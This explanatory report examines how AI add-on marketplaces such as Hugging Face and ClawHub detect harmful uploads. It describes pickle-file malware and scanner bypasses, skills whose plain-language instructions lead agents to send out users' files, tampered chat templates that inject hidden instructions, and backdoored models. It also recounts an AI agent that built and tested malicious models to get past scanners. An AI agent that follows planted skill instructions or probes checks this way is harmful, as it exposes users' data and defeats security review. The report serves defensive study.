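# How well marketplaces for AI model add-ons catch harmful uploads

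## What are model add-ons, and why might their marketplaces be a good place to stop harm?

A model add-on is anything a third party publishes to change or extend what an AI model does. Some add-ons are complete models, stored as weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Others are small files that give an existing model a new drawing style, chatbots set up for one purpose, or folders of instructions for an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, opening files and running commands). Most users get add-ons from a marketplace rather than building them. A marketplace is a site where third parties publish add-ons, free or paid, for others to find and install. Developers also call a site that hosts model files a hub, and Hugging Face is the largest general one. Civitai concentrates on image generation. OpenAI runs a store for customised versions of ChatGPT, and ClawHub distributes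 instruction folders for OpenClaw, an open-source agent that went viral in early 2026.

Strangers publish add-ons on all of these sites, and some of those add-ons steal, deceive or abuse. Because so many downloads come from so few sites, a check at the marketplace might stop a harmful add-on before it reaches anyone. How well this can work depends on what the add-on is, where it runs and who wants it.

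### What each kind of add-on can touch

The largest kind of add-on is a full set of model weights. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, found that one of the ten most downloaded models on Hugging Face in August 2023 was a speech recogniser that a Brazilian doctoral student had adapted from one of Facebook's. A journalist could download such a model and transcribe interviews on a laptop. The weights are only numbers and can't do anything on their own, but the program that opens them has the journalist's access to the laptop. If the file also contains hidden code, that code gets the same access.

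Many visitors never download anything. *Adoption of Watermarking for Generative AI Systems in Practice* (2025) describes the two ways they can try a model in the browser on Hugging Face: a small input box on the model's page, and Spaces, which are separate pages where developers host whole applications. In both cases, the model runs on servers and receives only what the visitor types or uploads.

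A LoRA adapter is a small file of extra weights for an existing model. Someone illustrating a children's book might add a watercolour adapter to Stable Diffusion, a freely downloadable image model. The adapter runs wherever the main model runs, at home or on a rented server, and changes only the pictures the model produces. Those pictures can do damage if the adapter reproduces a real person's face.

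Custom GPTs work differently because they stay on OpenAI's servers. A custom GPT is a version of ChatGPT that a user has set up with instructions, files and sometimes outside services. For example, a teacher might make one that quizzes pupils on a reading list. It can access the conversation, whatever the pupil uploads, and any service the teacher has connected. These connections are called plugins (OpenAI's later names include actions, apps and connectors). A plugin that finds restaurant tables sends part of the user's request to another company's computers, and one linked to the user's email account may be able to read their mail.

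Skills have the widest reach. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent a task. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, give the example of a skill that summarises a spreadsheet file. When the user asks for a summary, the agent loads the instructions into the text it is working from and follows them, running the bundled scripts if necessary, all with its own privileges. On a personal computer, these may include access to documents, saved passwords and the command line. Xiong and Zhang (2026) point out in *After the Party* that the same skill text carries different powers under different host settings. They searched ClawHub's skills for text that points to sensitive abilities, such as running commands, using the network or handling credentials, and found some in 85% of the skills they could read.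 Few skills would be worth installing if they had no access to anything. The search matched words and patterns, including web addresses, so it shows how common these abilities are, but not whether anyone intended harm.

### File formats and the chat template

For years, developers commonly saved weights as pickle files. Pickle is a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which can include calls to other code. Opening a pickle file therefore runs whatever code its author put there. Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a description of them, with no code to run. This closes off that route for malware but doesn't affect how the model behaves once loaded.

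GGUF is a file format for people who run models on their own computers. It packs the weights, the settings and a chat template into a single file. The template is a short script that joins the turns of a conversation into the continuous text a language model reads, and marks where the operator's instructions stop and the user's message starts. It runs every time the user sends a message, so anyone who alters it can add words that the model will read and the user will never see. The weights can remain identical to those of a trusted original, so a hub that compares only the weights would find no difference.

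### Three kinds of harm

An add-on can harm the person who installs it, as other malware does, by stealing passwords or giving someone else control of the computer. In the ClawHavoc campaign, which came to light in February 2026, attackers distributed hundreds of malicious skills through ClawHub, according to Yang and colleagues. The researchers distinguish attacks in a skill's scripts from attacks in its plain-language instructions, where an innocent-looking step has the agent send the user's file to an outsider. Attacks of the second kind need no code, so security tools that look for code may miss them.

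An add-on can also contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. For example, a programming model with a backdoor might write sound code for everyone except the employees of one company. Those employees would get bad code from a model that passed every ordinary test, even though no outside program ran and no files went missing.

The remaining kind is harm to other people from an add-on that works as advertised, such as an adapter for making sexual images of a real woman or a model altered to help with cyberattacks. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) reports finding more than 29,000 models by searching Civitai and Hugging Face for terms that commonly accompany models for non-consensual sexual imagery and child abuse imagery. Some of the terms are everyday words such as "realistic", so a moderator would have to check the models to find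 out how many are abusive.

These harms call for different responses from a marketplace, mainly because they have different victims. An add-on that steals passwords harms the person who installs it, so that person would welcome a warning. A deepfake adapter harms the people it is used to depict, and a warning would only confirm to someone looking for one that they had found it.

### Why hosting sites attract regulators, and why models are hard to moderate

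Gorwa, of the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, and Veale, of University College London's law faculty, argued for looking at marketplaces. Early on, researchers posted trained models wherever they liked, and finding one that worked with one's own software was a matter of luck. Hugging Face put the models in one place and made them easy to run. Universities and industry laboratories now routinely publish there, which in Gorwa and Veale's view makes the site a potential "chokepoint" for AI policy. They use the broader term "regulatory access point" for a place where rules can take effect because an identifiable company controls what the public can reach.

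The law has mostly overlooked model marketplaces. The heaviest duties in the European Union's Digital Services Act begin at 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub, the software-sharing site where developers also post models, reported 11 to 12 million in August 2023, and Gorwa and Veale thought Hugging Face was probably smaller. The EU's AI Act concentrates on those who develop and deploy systems. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the risk disclosures in that act and in California's frontier AI law apply mainly to models trained with very large amounts of computation, above 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations respectively. A hobbyist adapting a model uses far less than either amount. The marketplace hosting such an upload may be the only organisation involved that has both the means to act and something to lose.

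It would still face an unusually hard moderation job, because a model both contains content and is a tool.

Models contain content in that they retain some of their training data. Gorwa and Veale cite research showing that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also reassemble information into forms that were not in the data, such as an artist's style, a person's voice, or a biography pieced together from scattered facts. This may already have legal consequences. British law on child abuse imagery covers data that someone can convert into an indecent image, and Gorwa and Veale have no doubt that some image models would qualify under some conditions. However, moderators cannot inspect a file of weights the way they can a photograph, and its contents may become clear only after thousands of people have used it.

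People use models, like other tools, in ways their makers never planned. Gorwa and Veale offer three tests a moderator might apply: intended use, as the uploader describes it; realised use, meaning evidence that somebody has misused the model; and potential use, judged from what the model can do. They liken these to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. Intended use takes by far the least work to check, because the moderator only has to read the page, but it is also the easiest for a dishonest uploader to disguise. The other two require monitoring of the outside world or expert testing, and few small companies can afford either across hundreds of thousands of uploads.

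The two authors studied only sites that accept models and left out OpenAI's GPT Store. Their reasoning extends easily to skills. For example, a skill that searches a network for weak passwords is as useful to an attacker as it is to the network's administrator.

### GPT-4chan

Gorwa and Veale open their article with a case that shows how unprepared a marketplace could be. On 3 June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a Swiss researcher with a large YouTube following, released a video about a model he called GPT-4chan. He had trained GPT-J further on a published collection of more than 130 million posts from a 4chan message board notorious for racism, then used bots running the model to write over 30,000 posts on the same board in a few days. Kilcher also uploaded the model to Hugging Face, where anybody could download it or try it in the browser.

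People complained on the model's discussion page, in a thread called *Decision to Post* opened by the user KCramer. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, replied there that he disapproved of the experiment on 4chan but that the company had decided, "after a lot of internal debate", to leave the model up on condition that it had clear warnings and no demonstration in the browser. He thought researchers could learn from the model about the nastier parts of the web and the weaknesses of existing tests. One user answered that downloads were more dangerous than the browser demonstration, because someone who has downloaded the model can automate the posting, as Kilcher had just shown, while someone typing prompts in the browser gets only one message at a time.

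Hugging Face then quickly released a gating feature, which restricts who may download a model. Delangue announced the first version on 7 June. Fortune (2022) reported that the model had been downloaded more than 1,000 times by then. Soon afterwards the company blocked access altogether. Its staff explained that they "couldn't identify a licensing / gating mechanism" that would limit the model to research. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reported a final total of more than 1,400 downloads and said that several people had already posted copies elsewhere. One of them advertised a copy in the Hugging Face thread.

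All this happened before the company had a content policy for such a case. It had little more than terms of service that let it remove anything that caused it "a concern". The policy that followed in August 2022 gave rules for comments and discussions, but principles for judging models came only in June 2023.

In his defence, Kilcher asked critics to name one concrete harm that GPT-4chan made possible and that GPT-J, or the older GPT-2, did not. The Gradient answered that a finished model saves a would-be harasser the work of making one. Kilcher was probably right that GPT-4chan made no new harm possible, but The Gradient's answer matters more for a marketplace, because the service it provides is saving people work, including harassers.

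### Four conditions for a chokepoint

A marketplace can serve as a chokepoint, a place where one check affects most of the flow, only if it meets four conditions. Most of the traffic must pass through it, the harm must be visible there, the operator must be willing to act, and the alternatives must be poor, or people will use those instead.

A marketplace's size gives a first indication of its traffic. In *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face and published current figures for the site. The best numbers for skills come from researchers who copied the catalogues.

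| Marketplace | Size | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Over 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications; over 18 million users | September 2026 | Huang |
| Civitai | Tens of thousands of models; an estimated 25 to 30 million visits a month | August to October 2023 | Gorwa and Veale |
| ClawHub | 68,096 skills | 14 July 2026 | Xiong and Zhang |
| ClawHub | 85,130 skills collected | Paper of November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |
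| SkillsMP, a catalogue of skills | Over 4 million skill files indexed | Paper of November 2026 | Yang and colleagues |

The Civitai figures are three years old, so they are only a rough guide. ClawHub had 33,399 listings in March 2026, and any reviewers it hired that month had twice as many to cover by late June.

Even a large marketplace may not be the only way add-ons reach users. Add-ons for image models are mostly distributed through Civitai and Hugging Face, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* says distribution has increasingly shifted to those sites. A custom GPT works only inside ChatGPT, so OpenAI can check it both at publication and during use. Skills are available from many places. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026) draws on 138,000 skill files from GitHub as well as a registry, and *@skills* (2026) lists companies such as Amazon Web Services, Google and Stripe that publish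 official skills in their own repositories. Within ClawHub, however, Xiong and Zhang found that the top tenth of skills drew 47% of all downloads, so carefully reviewing about 6,500 skills would have covered nearly half the recorded downloads in June. That review would miss a newly uploaded malicious skill until many people had already downloaded it.

How visible the harm is depends on its kind and on timing. A scanner can find malicious code in a pickle file, but a backdoor is harder to find because it is spread through millions of numbers. An adapter for making sexual deepfakes may have a title that reveals its purpose, or a bland one. For downloaded weights, the marketplace is often the last place where anyone but the user can check for harm, so nobody else is likely to catch what it misses. *Beyond Training* (2026) observes that a model running on a customer's own machine, without network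 supervision, has no shared monitoring.

A marketplace's willingness to stop harmful uploads depends partly on money and partly on the attitudes of the people who run it. Hugging Face took days to block GPT-4chan and did so over the objections of some of its users. Civitai began with almost no moderation. When users asked about its legal responsibilities, its staff replied that "none of us are lawyers" and that they had copied their terms of service from standard ones.

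Sceptics' best evidence against trying to stop harm at marketplaces is that people can share models elsewhere. Meta released its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers only, and people soon put it on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator. A marketplace named Shoggoth appeared in 2023 on similar technology, designed so that nobody could moderate it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that closing access to open models, on its own, moves the security problem to places that are harder to see and govern.

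That conclusion is sound for determined users, but a copy on a file-sharing network lacks the search page, sample pictures and browser demonstration, so people who are merely curious may not bother with it. The effect of a takedown also depends on the type of harm. People who want a deepfake adapter will look for it elsewhere after a marketplace removes it, but nobody goes looking for a password stealer, so its author has to find a new way to put it in front of victims.

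## What do marketplaces check before and after they list an add-on?

Marketplaces check uploads in two ways. A security scan looks for files that would harm the person who installs them. Most of this scanning is done by scanners, which are programs that inspect an upload and label it safe, suspicious or malicious. A policy review looks for add-ons that break the site's rules, such as an adapter for making sexual images of a real woman. An upload can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a deepfake adapter saved as safetensors can pass the security scan because it contains no malware, while a password stealer packaged with a speech recogniser may pass the policy review because its description looks respectable.

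Scanning add-ons before publishing them makes honest developers wait, but scanning them afterward means the first people to download a malicious add-on get no warning. Hugging Face scans after upload. ClawHub did the same in early 2026 but now holds new releases until its checks finish.

### Hugging Face

Before uploading a model to Hugging Face, developers must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that someone could use their content to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archive page last updated in October 2026. That wording leaves the choice of steps to the uploader. The policy also bans non-consensual sexual content and other people's private information (ConductAtlas' *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*), as well as malicious code and cryptomining (ConductAtlas'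 *Platform Abuse and Security Violations*).

Hugging Face's security checks start after the files are uploaded. It runs every file through a malware scanner at each commit (a saved change to the project), according to its *Malware Scanning* page. A file has no badge while the scan is running, which can take a few minutes, or if the scan failed, so visitors can't tell which is the case. If the scanner finds an unsafe file, visitors see a warning and Hugging Face advises the owner to remove the file. Once it is removed, the project appears as safe again. Visitors must therefore decide whether to use the file, and the uploader, who may be the attacker, decides whether to remove it. Developers who fetch models with a line of code may never open the page where the warning appears.

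Several other scanners check the same files. Hugging Face built picklescan to check pickle files and brought in outside firms because other formats can also run an attacker's code, according to its *Third-party scanner* page on the security company JFrog. Another partner, Protect AI, supplies a scanner called Guardian, which Hugging Face says also draws on reports from outside bug hunters. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes automatic blocking of threats for Guardian's paying customers. Those companies can therefore have stricter controls than the public site, which responds to an unsafe file with a warning.

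Hugging Face relies at least partly on reports to find models that break the rules on consent or abuse, which none of these tools is built to judge. According to its *Moderation* guide, anyone reporting a project picks a reason (ethical issue, legal issue, not working, or other) and writes a description, which opens a public discussion. Reports about comments go to the moderation team instead. A public thread lets other users add evidence, as they did with GPT-4chan, but it works badly for some complaints. For example, a woman who finds a model trained on her face would have to draw attention to it to report it this way.

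Hugging Face can remove or disable content, or suspend or close an account. According to ConductAtlas, users can contest a decision by complaining to the company's legal address or by going to a certified out-of-court dispute body. Copyright disputes follow a separate procedure, in which the claimant has 14 US business days to take legal action if the uploader files a valid counter-notice. The *Hugging Face* guide from eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, notes that the company says it removes models that breach its policies. It also notes reports that users have uploaded models capable of making non-consensual sexual material.

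### ClawHub's first scanning system

ClawHub's checks changed repeatedly during 2026. In February, after the ClawHavoc campaign, OpenClaw announced a partnership with VirusTotal, a service that runs files past dozens of antivirus engines. Each new skill went through these steps:

1. ClawHub packed the skill's files into one archive and computed a fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the files change.
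2. It looked up the fingerprint at VirusTotal. If VirusTotal had already analysed an identical package, the result came back at once.
3. If not, ClawHub sent the whole package to VirusTotal, where a language model called Code Insight read the instructions and scripts and summarised what they would do.
4. ClawHub approved skills that Code Insight called benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, and blocked downloads of malicious ones.
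5. It scanned all active skills again every day, in case a skill that had looked clean turned out to be malicious.

The third step matters most for new attacks, because a fingerprint matches only an exact copy. OpenClaw said that VirusTotal already checked Hugging Face's files by fingerprint, and that ClawHub went further by sending whole packages for analysis. OpenClaw also called the system "not a silver bullet", because a harmful instruction in ordinary English won't match any virus signature.

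A suspicious skill stayed available, and users of the command-line installer could override the warning on it. The installer didn't let them override the block on a malicious skill. The scan ran after publication, so a new skill could be public before anyone knew the result.

### How ClawHub decides now

By May, Code Insight's verdicts had become advisory under OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation* policy. But if ClawHub's own static scanner, which matches files against a list of known warning signs, labelled a skill malicious, ClawHub automatically hid everything that publisher had listed, and anything they uploaded later started out hidden. A single false match could therefore hide a developer's entire catalogue until an administrator lifted the hold. When the scanner found only suspicious matches, ClawHub sent them to moderators as evidence and did not hide anything.

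By July, static findings alone no longer blocked a skill either, according to OpenClaw's *Security Audits* page. ClawScan, ClawHub's own review system, now makes the main judgement. It uses a language model to weigh the skill's instructions, files, requested permissions and scanner results, along with any explanation from the publisher, and checks whether the skill's powers match its stated purpose. For instance, access to a user's blog account makes sense for a skill that publishes posts but not for one that converts units.

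In July, ClawHub was running a static scanner, Nvidia's SkillSpector scanner, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, according to OpenClaw's *ClawScan* (2026) documentation. SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and excessive permissions. In November, Yang and colleagues also listed Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, a scanner that uses an AI agent to read the files, audit the code and then review its own findings.

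OpenClaw had a practical reason not to let one scanner block skills. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, studied the 67,453 skills that had a ClawScan verdict on 31 May. SkillSpector had flagged 48.7% of them, so blocking every flagged skill would have removed nearly half the marketplace, including many useful skills. For example, SkillSpector gave its top risk score of 100 to a skill that copies meeting notes to the user's computer, because the skill uses the login from the user's desktop app. ClawScan still labelled the skill clean because it does this openly.

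ClawScan can also label a skill malicious when the scanners find nothing. Of the 206 skills it labelled malicious, 50 had no positive result from VirusTotal, SkillSpector or the static scanner. For those 50, ClawScan relied on other evidence, such as where the skill came from and its moderation history.

ClawHub now holds back a new release until the checks finish. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing* guide, as of late November, a pending release stays out of search and nobody can install or download it. If the checks find malicious content, fail repeatedly or run out of time, ClawHub doesn't publish the release. On Hugging Face, by contrast, a file whose scan has failed stays on the page without a badge.

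The audit result appears on the skill's page as one of several labels. "Malicious" means users should not install the skill. "Review" and "Warn" are only cautions. "Review" means users should read the findings first, and "Warn" indicates a more serious concern. "Pass" means the audit found no visible issue above low risk. A separate risk level describes how much power the skill would have if it worked as intended, so a legitimate skill can still have a high risk level.

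All of this is static analysis, which reads files without running them. Dynamic analysis runs the files in isolation and watches what they do. According to a sample of ClawHub's *Security audit* pages, ClawScan doesn't execute the skill. Koc and colleagues consider dynamic analysis the most accurate way to judge a skill's risk, but say it takes a lot of resources to run across a whole registry.

### Where ClawHub's security scan becomes a policy review

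ClawHub's "malicious" label covers more than malware. Koc and colleagues describe a browser-automation skill that openly advertised ways around CAPTCHAs and bot detection. ClawScan labelled it malicious because it was designed for abuse, even though it wasn't necessarily a danger to the person installing it. The researchers compare this to how antivirus companies may flag "potentially unwanted" programs while keeping them in a separate category from malware.

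The "suspicious" label is even broader. A skill for controlling Roku televisions, written by a well-known OpenClaw maintainer, received it because the description didn't properly disclose some of the ways the skill could send commands. The researchers regarded the skill as genuine. A developer could reasonably resent honest work getting the same label as a possible attack, although the warning did tell users something the description had left out.

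Mixing the two kinds of review lets ClawHub act against tools that no antivirus engine would recognise. It also means that users can't tell from the "malicious" label alone whether a skill would have attacked them or someone else.

### Updates, reports and appeals

A skill that was safe when ClawHub approved it may become unsafe later. According to OpenClaw's *How ClawHub Works*, every update creates a new version that can't be altered, and the automatic checks run on that exact version. An attacker therefore can't swap new files into an approved release. But a skill may depend on an outside service whose owner can change it without touching the skill. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice assistant, which found that developers could change the software behind a skill after approval. Scanning the skill's files every day would not reveal such a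 change.

ClawHub also takes reports from signed-in users about malicious listings, impersonation, misleading descriptions and undeclared permissions. According to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* page, users should report ordinary security flaws in a skill's own code to its developer instead. Reports only help if people look closely at what they install, and there is little sign that many do. Xiong and Zhang found in June that 78% of ClawHub's listings had neither a star nor a comment. Some users may have examined a skill without leaving either, but moderators can't rely on users to find what the scanners miss.

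ClawHub automates some enforcement against publishers. It checks for signs of abuse every day and warns any publisher who reaches its threshold for a possible ban. If the publisher is still over the threshold at the next eligible scan after the warning's deadline, ClawHub may act against the account without waiting for a person to decide.

If ClawHub blocks a version as malicious, the developer can download the scan results, fix the problem and submit a new version. Moderators can lift a hold after confirming a false alarm, and people who have lost access to their accounts can submit an appeal form. Honest developers need the detailed scan results to make repairs, but attackers can also use them to see what the scanners found.

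### skills.sh, SkillsMP and other marketplaces

Other skill marketplaces use between zero and three scanners. According to Yang and colleagues, skills.sh uses scanners from the security companies Snyk, Socket and Gen Digital. All three run as remote services with closed code, so the researchers could not examine how they produce their results. A smaller site, SkillMD, combines Nvidia's SkillSpector with a scanner from Cisco and a simple check of its own, which reports four kinds of capability but doesn't rate how serious they are.

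Yang and colleagues found no scanner on SkillsMP or skills.rest. Some of the four million files that SkillsMP indexes may have passed a check elsewhere, but SkillsMP does not check them itself. Someone who finds a skill there has to review its code and instructions themselves or run their own scanner.

Whether Anthropic scans add-ons for malware depends on the customer's plan, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026). In February the company opened a marketplace of skills and plugins for its Claude models to businesses on its Team plan, which covers 2 to 150 people. In August it began scanning those add-ons for malicious code, but only for Enterprise customers, who must buy at least 20 seats. Anthropic told everyone else to read the code themselves, which is a lot to ask of a ten-person firm because it is less likely than a large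 one to employ somebody who can.

Civitai's best-known rule bans models of real people. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that Civitai announced the ban in May 2025 under pressure from payment processors, and gave uploaders "a short period of time" before removing the models. A malware scanner would not flag an adapter just for reproducing an actress's face, so only a content policy like this one could cover it.

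OpenAI can also check a custom GPT while people are using it, but Hugging Face and ClawHub cannot do this for a copy that somebody has already downloaded.

The table compares the checks on five sites that host or index downloadable add-ons. Yang and colleagues recorded scanners but not appeals or enforcement, so sites that appear only in their list have dashes in those columns.

| Marketplace | Check before listing | Who or what does it | What it looks for | What a flag does | Re-check after updates | Appeal | Published enforcement figures |
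|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Uploader must reduce certain risks; malware scans follow upload | Uploader, then Hugging Face's and partners' scanners | Malware and unsafe file formats; user reports cover rule-breaking | Warns visitors and advises the owner to remove the file | At every commit | Complaint to the company or an outside dispute body | Partner's count of 4 million models scanned |
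| ClawHub | Automatic checks while the release is pending | Several scanners and a language model | Malware, undisclosed powers and tools for abuse | "Malicious" blocks; "Review" and "Warn" advise caution | Every new version; daily scans announced in February 2026 | Fix and resubmit, request a lifted hold, or use the account appeal form | Verdicts on 67,453 skills, 206 of them malicious |
| skills.sh | Security scans | Gen Digital, Snyk and Socket | Security risks | – | – | – | – |
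| SkillMD | Security scans | SkillMD, Cisco and Nvidia | Security risks and sensitive capabilities | – | – | – | – |
| SkillsMP | No scanner | Nobody | Nothing | No scanner flags | No scanner | – | – |

### What the platforms disclose about enforcement

The figures in the last column don't show how many harmful add-ons each site has removed. Protect AI's four million is the number of models scanned, whatever the result. ClawHub's figures are more informative. ClawScan labelled 61.9% of the skills clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. But these are automatic verdicts on skills that were public on a single day, so they exclude anything ClawHub had already taken down, and a "suspicious" verdict often didn't lead to removal.

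OpenClaw is unusually open about how it reaches its verdicts. It publishes its scanner setup and a dataset of results that it updates every week. This lets outside researchers run the same checks and propose improvements, but it also lets attackers run those checks.

OpenClaw discloses less about its own failures. Its *Security* policy is to keep flaws in the ClawHub service private by default, and to publish them when there is evidence of real harm to users or when users need to act. A platform failure that let malicious content reach users would qualify. Researchers have also lost some of the records they could use to check for themselves. The registry's public change history and the text of user comments both became unavailable during Xiong and Zhang's study.

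## How well do model hubs catch files that carry malware?

Hugging Face's scanners catch malicious code that resembles something their makers have seen before, but often miss the rest. Outside researchers found the malware in nearly all the cases made public between 2024 and 2026, and Hugging Face usually removed it within days of hearing about it. These cases don't show the scanners' success rate, because security companies rarely write about files that a scanner flagged on the day they were uploaded. They do show gaps in the scanners, some of which were publicly known before attackers used them.

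### Why opening a pickle file can run code

A pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding an object. Most are harmless, such as making a list or adding a number to it. A few tell Python to fetch a function and call it. These let developers save any kind of object, including kinds they defined themselves, but they are dangerous because the format doesn't limit which functions a file can call.

*SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) counts 68 kinds of instruction in pickle files, six of which can reach code outside the file. Python carries out these instructions while it loads the model, so an attacker can use the six to run commands on the user's computer. For example, a student who loads a malicious translation model runs the attacker's code before the model translates a word.

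This matters because developers still use pickle. Ohayon and colleagues at Ariel University in Israel report that users added more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 in safetensors. Pickle comes with Python, and PyTorch, one of the most popular toolkits for building models, has long relied on it. Pickle also lets a developer send a model's design and weights in one file, while safetensors carries only the weights.

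### What a list of forbidden functions misses

Picklescan reads a pickle file's instructions without running them and checks the functions they refer to against a list of dangerous ones. Most other pickle scanners work in much the same way, according to Ohayon and colleagues.

Picklescan's list of dangerous functions can only contain those that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. Python and its libraries offer a huge number of others, some of which can run commands indirectly. The security company ReversingLabs notes that researchers at Checkmarx, another security firm, found such functions missing from the list. The maintainers can add each one when they learn of it, but an attacker needs only one that they don't know about.

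A longer list also causes more false alarms, because the scanner detects which functions a file uses but not why. For example, attackers can misuse a common Python function that looks up an object's properties, but a popular library also uses it in the routine settings files it saves alongside models. According to Ohayon and colleagues, about 98% of "unsafe" flags on Hugging Face are wrong. They add that an earlier study, MalHug, checked such files by hand and found that none was malicious. Developers who have seen many false warnings have little reason to heed the next one.

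Another approach is to list the functions a file may use and refuse everything else. PyTorch's restricted loading mode works along these lines, and recent versions use it by default. According to figures that Ohayon and colleagues cite, it stops about 15% of the files on Hugging Face from loading. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) argues that overly strict lists delay developers' work and encourage them to switch the protection off. JFrog prefers a list of forbidden functions that a research team keeps up to date, and it sells a product of this kind. The 15% figure still gives its objection some weight, because users who want a blocked model can turn the restriction off, and many probably will.

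### The first cases, in 2024 and 2025

In 2024 JFrog searched Hugging Face and flagged about 100 models that contained malicious code. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* points out that many of them seemed to come from a South Korean research network, so security researchers may have uploaded them. Someone testing whether a hub will accept a malicious file has to upload one, and to outsiders that upload looks like an attack. It is also unclear whether several later cases were attacks or tests.

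ReversingLabs reported two malicious models to Hugging Face on 20 January 2025 and published its findings in February. Both would have given an attacker remote control of the victim's computer, and Hugging Face's scanning had not marked either as unsafe. Neither imitated a popular model, and ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of a new technique than an attempt to infect many people. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed the scanning tool Picklescan to address the weakness that had let them through.

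Picklescan didn't process the files the way Python does, so it never properly examined code that Python would have run. A longer list would not have helped in this case. JFrog considers it crucial that any scanner interpret a file exactly as the loading program would.

In December 2025 JFrog published three more flaws in Picklescan, the most widely used pickle scanner. Each was rated 9.3 out of 10 for severity, and any of them could have kept the scanner from recognising a malicious file as dangerous. JFrog had told the maintainers on 29 June, and they released a fix on 2 September, so the scanner had these flaws for at least nine weeks. JFrog doesn't say how long they had existed before that.

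JFrog advises companies to discard any model whose scan fails for any reason. Hugging Face instead leaves such a file available without a badge, which helps attackers who can make the scan fail.

According to ReversingLabs, Hugging Face could ban pickle files, do nothing about them, or make them as safe as possible. Hugging Face chose the third option, so it has to keep fixing scanners for a format that was never meant for files from untrusted sources.

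### Cases in 2026

On 27 March 2026, someone uploaded a fake version of Qwen2, a popular language model from China, to Hugging Face. Loading it would have given an attacker command-line access to the user's computer. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), published three days later on security researcher Hala Ali's website, reports that the file had been downloaded 108 times by then, and that every scanner on the page either reported "No issue" or still had the file in its queue. Academic researchers had already documented the weakness that let the file through.

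A much simpler check, comparing the file's size with its settings file, would have caught it. The settings file described a model that needs about 300 megabytes of weights, but the actual file was about 10 kilobytes. The uploader had also saved 12 changes over two days, apparently to refine the attack. Hugging Face scans every change and shows the result on the page, so an attacker can use the hub to test whether a file will pass.

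*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a LoRA upload that Hugging Face's scanners had flagged as unsafe, but that anyone could still download when Ali reported it on 5 May. When she loaded its files in a controlled setting, they ran commands, collected details of the computer, including settings in which developers often keep passwords, and connected to outside servers. The upload's name suggested it was a test, and the uploader may have been another researcher.

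Two days later HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found a copycat of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. The uploader had copied OpenAI's description almost word for word, then added instructions to run a program that stole passwords and cryptocurrency from Windows computers. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository* (2026), the copycat reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours.

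HiddenLayer thought those figures were almost certainly fake. Of the 667 accounts that liked the model, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. The download count therefore doesn't show how many people the program infected. But because the malware was at the top of the list, people browsing for new models would still have seen it first. HiddenLayer also found six related uploads from another account, all dated 24 April, almost two weeks earlier.

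The largest campaign of the year began in September. Pluto Security, another security company, traced 31 malicious repositories (project folders on the hub) to seven accounts. The uploads posed as small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run servers with graphics cards. Some models need their own Python code to work, so loading programs have a setting that lets it run. If the user had turned that setting on, the fake models installed software that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker, and some versions also allowed remote control of the server. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes Pluto's report in Russian.

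The fake repositories drew more than 32,000 downloads, 28,412 of them from one that contained no model. Antipov reports that scanners from Protect AI and JFrog, both Hugging Face partners, checked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not recognise what the Python code did. The code was an ordinary script that did not rely on a software flaw. Hugging Face removed the accounts after complaints, but 19 more repositories appeared within days, and one copy of the most popular fake was still available when Pluto published its findings in October.

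The attacker seems to have earned little. Pluto estimated that the main wallet took in about $5,000. It also saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator noticed. As in the HiddenLayer case, downloads probably far outnumbered infected computers.

JFrog concluded that an unidentified person had used an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to build, publish and test malicious models. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent published a fake Llama model on 24 November that stole passwords and access keys. Fourteen seconds later, the agent's own test triggered the malware, which posted the agent's keys online. About five hours after that, the same account published a second model under a new account name, and Hugging Face showed no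 warning for it.

Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. Only two of the 13 were finished malicious models. The agent had used most of the others to test how a loading program behaved. A human attacker could have done all this, but an agent makes it easy to keep trying variations until one gets past a scanner.

The table sets these cases side by side. A dash means that the account of the case gives no figure.

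| Made public | Uploads | Downloads | Time online | Scanner result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 100 models | – | – | – | *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, on JFrog |
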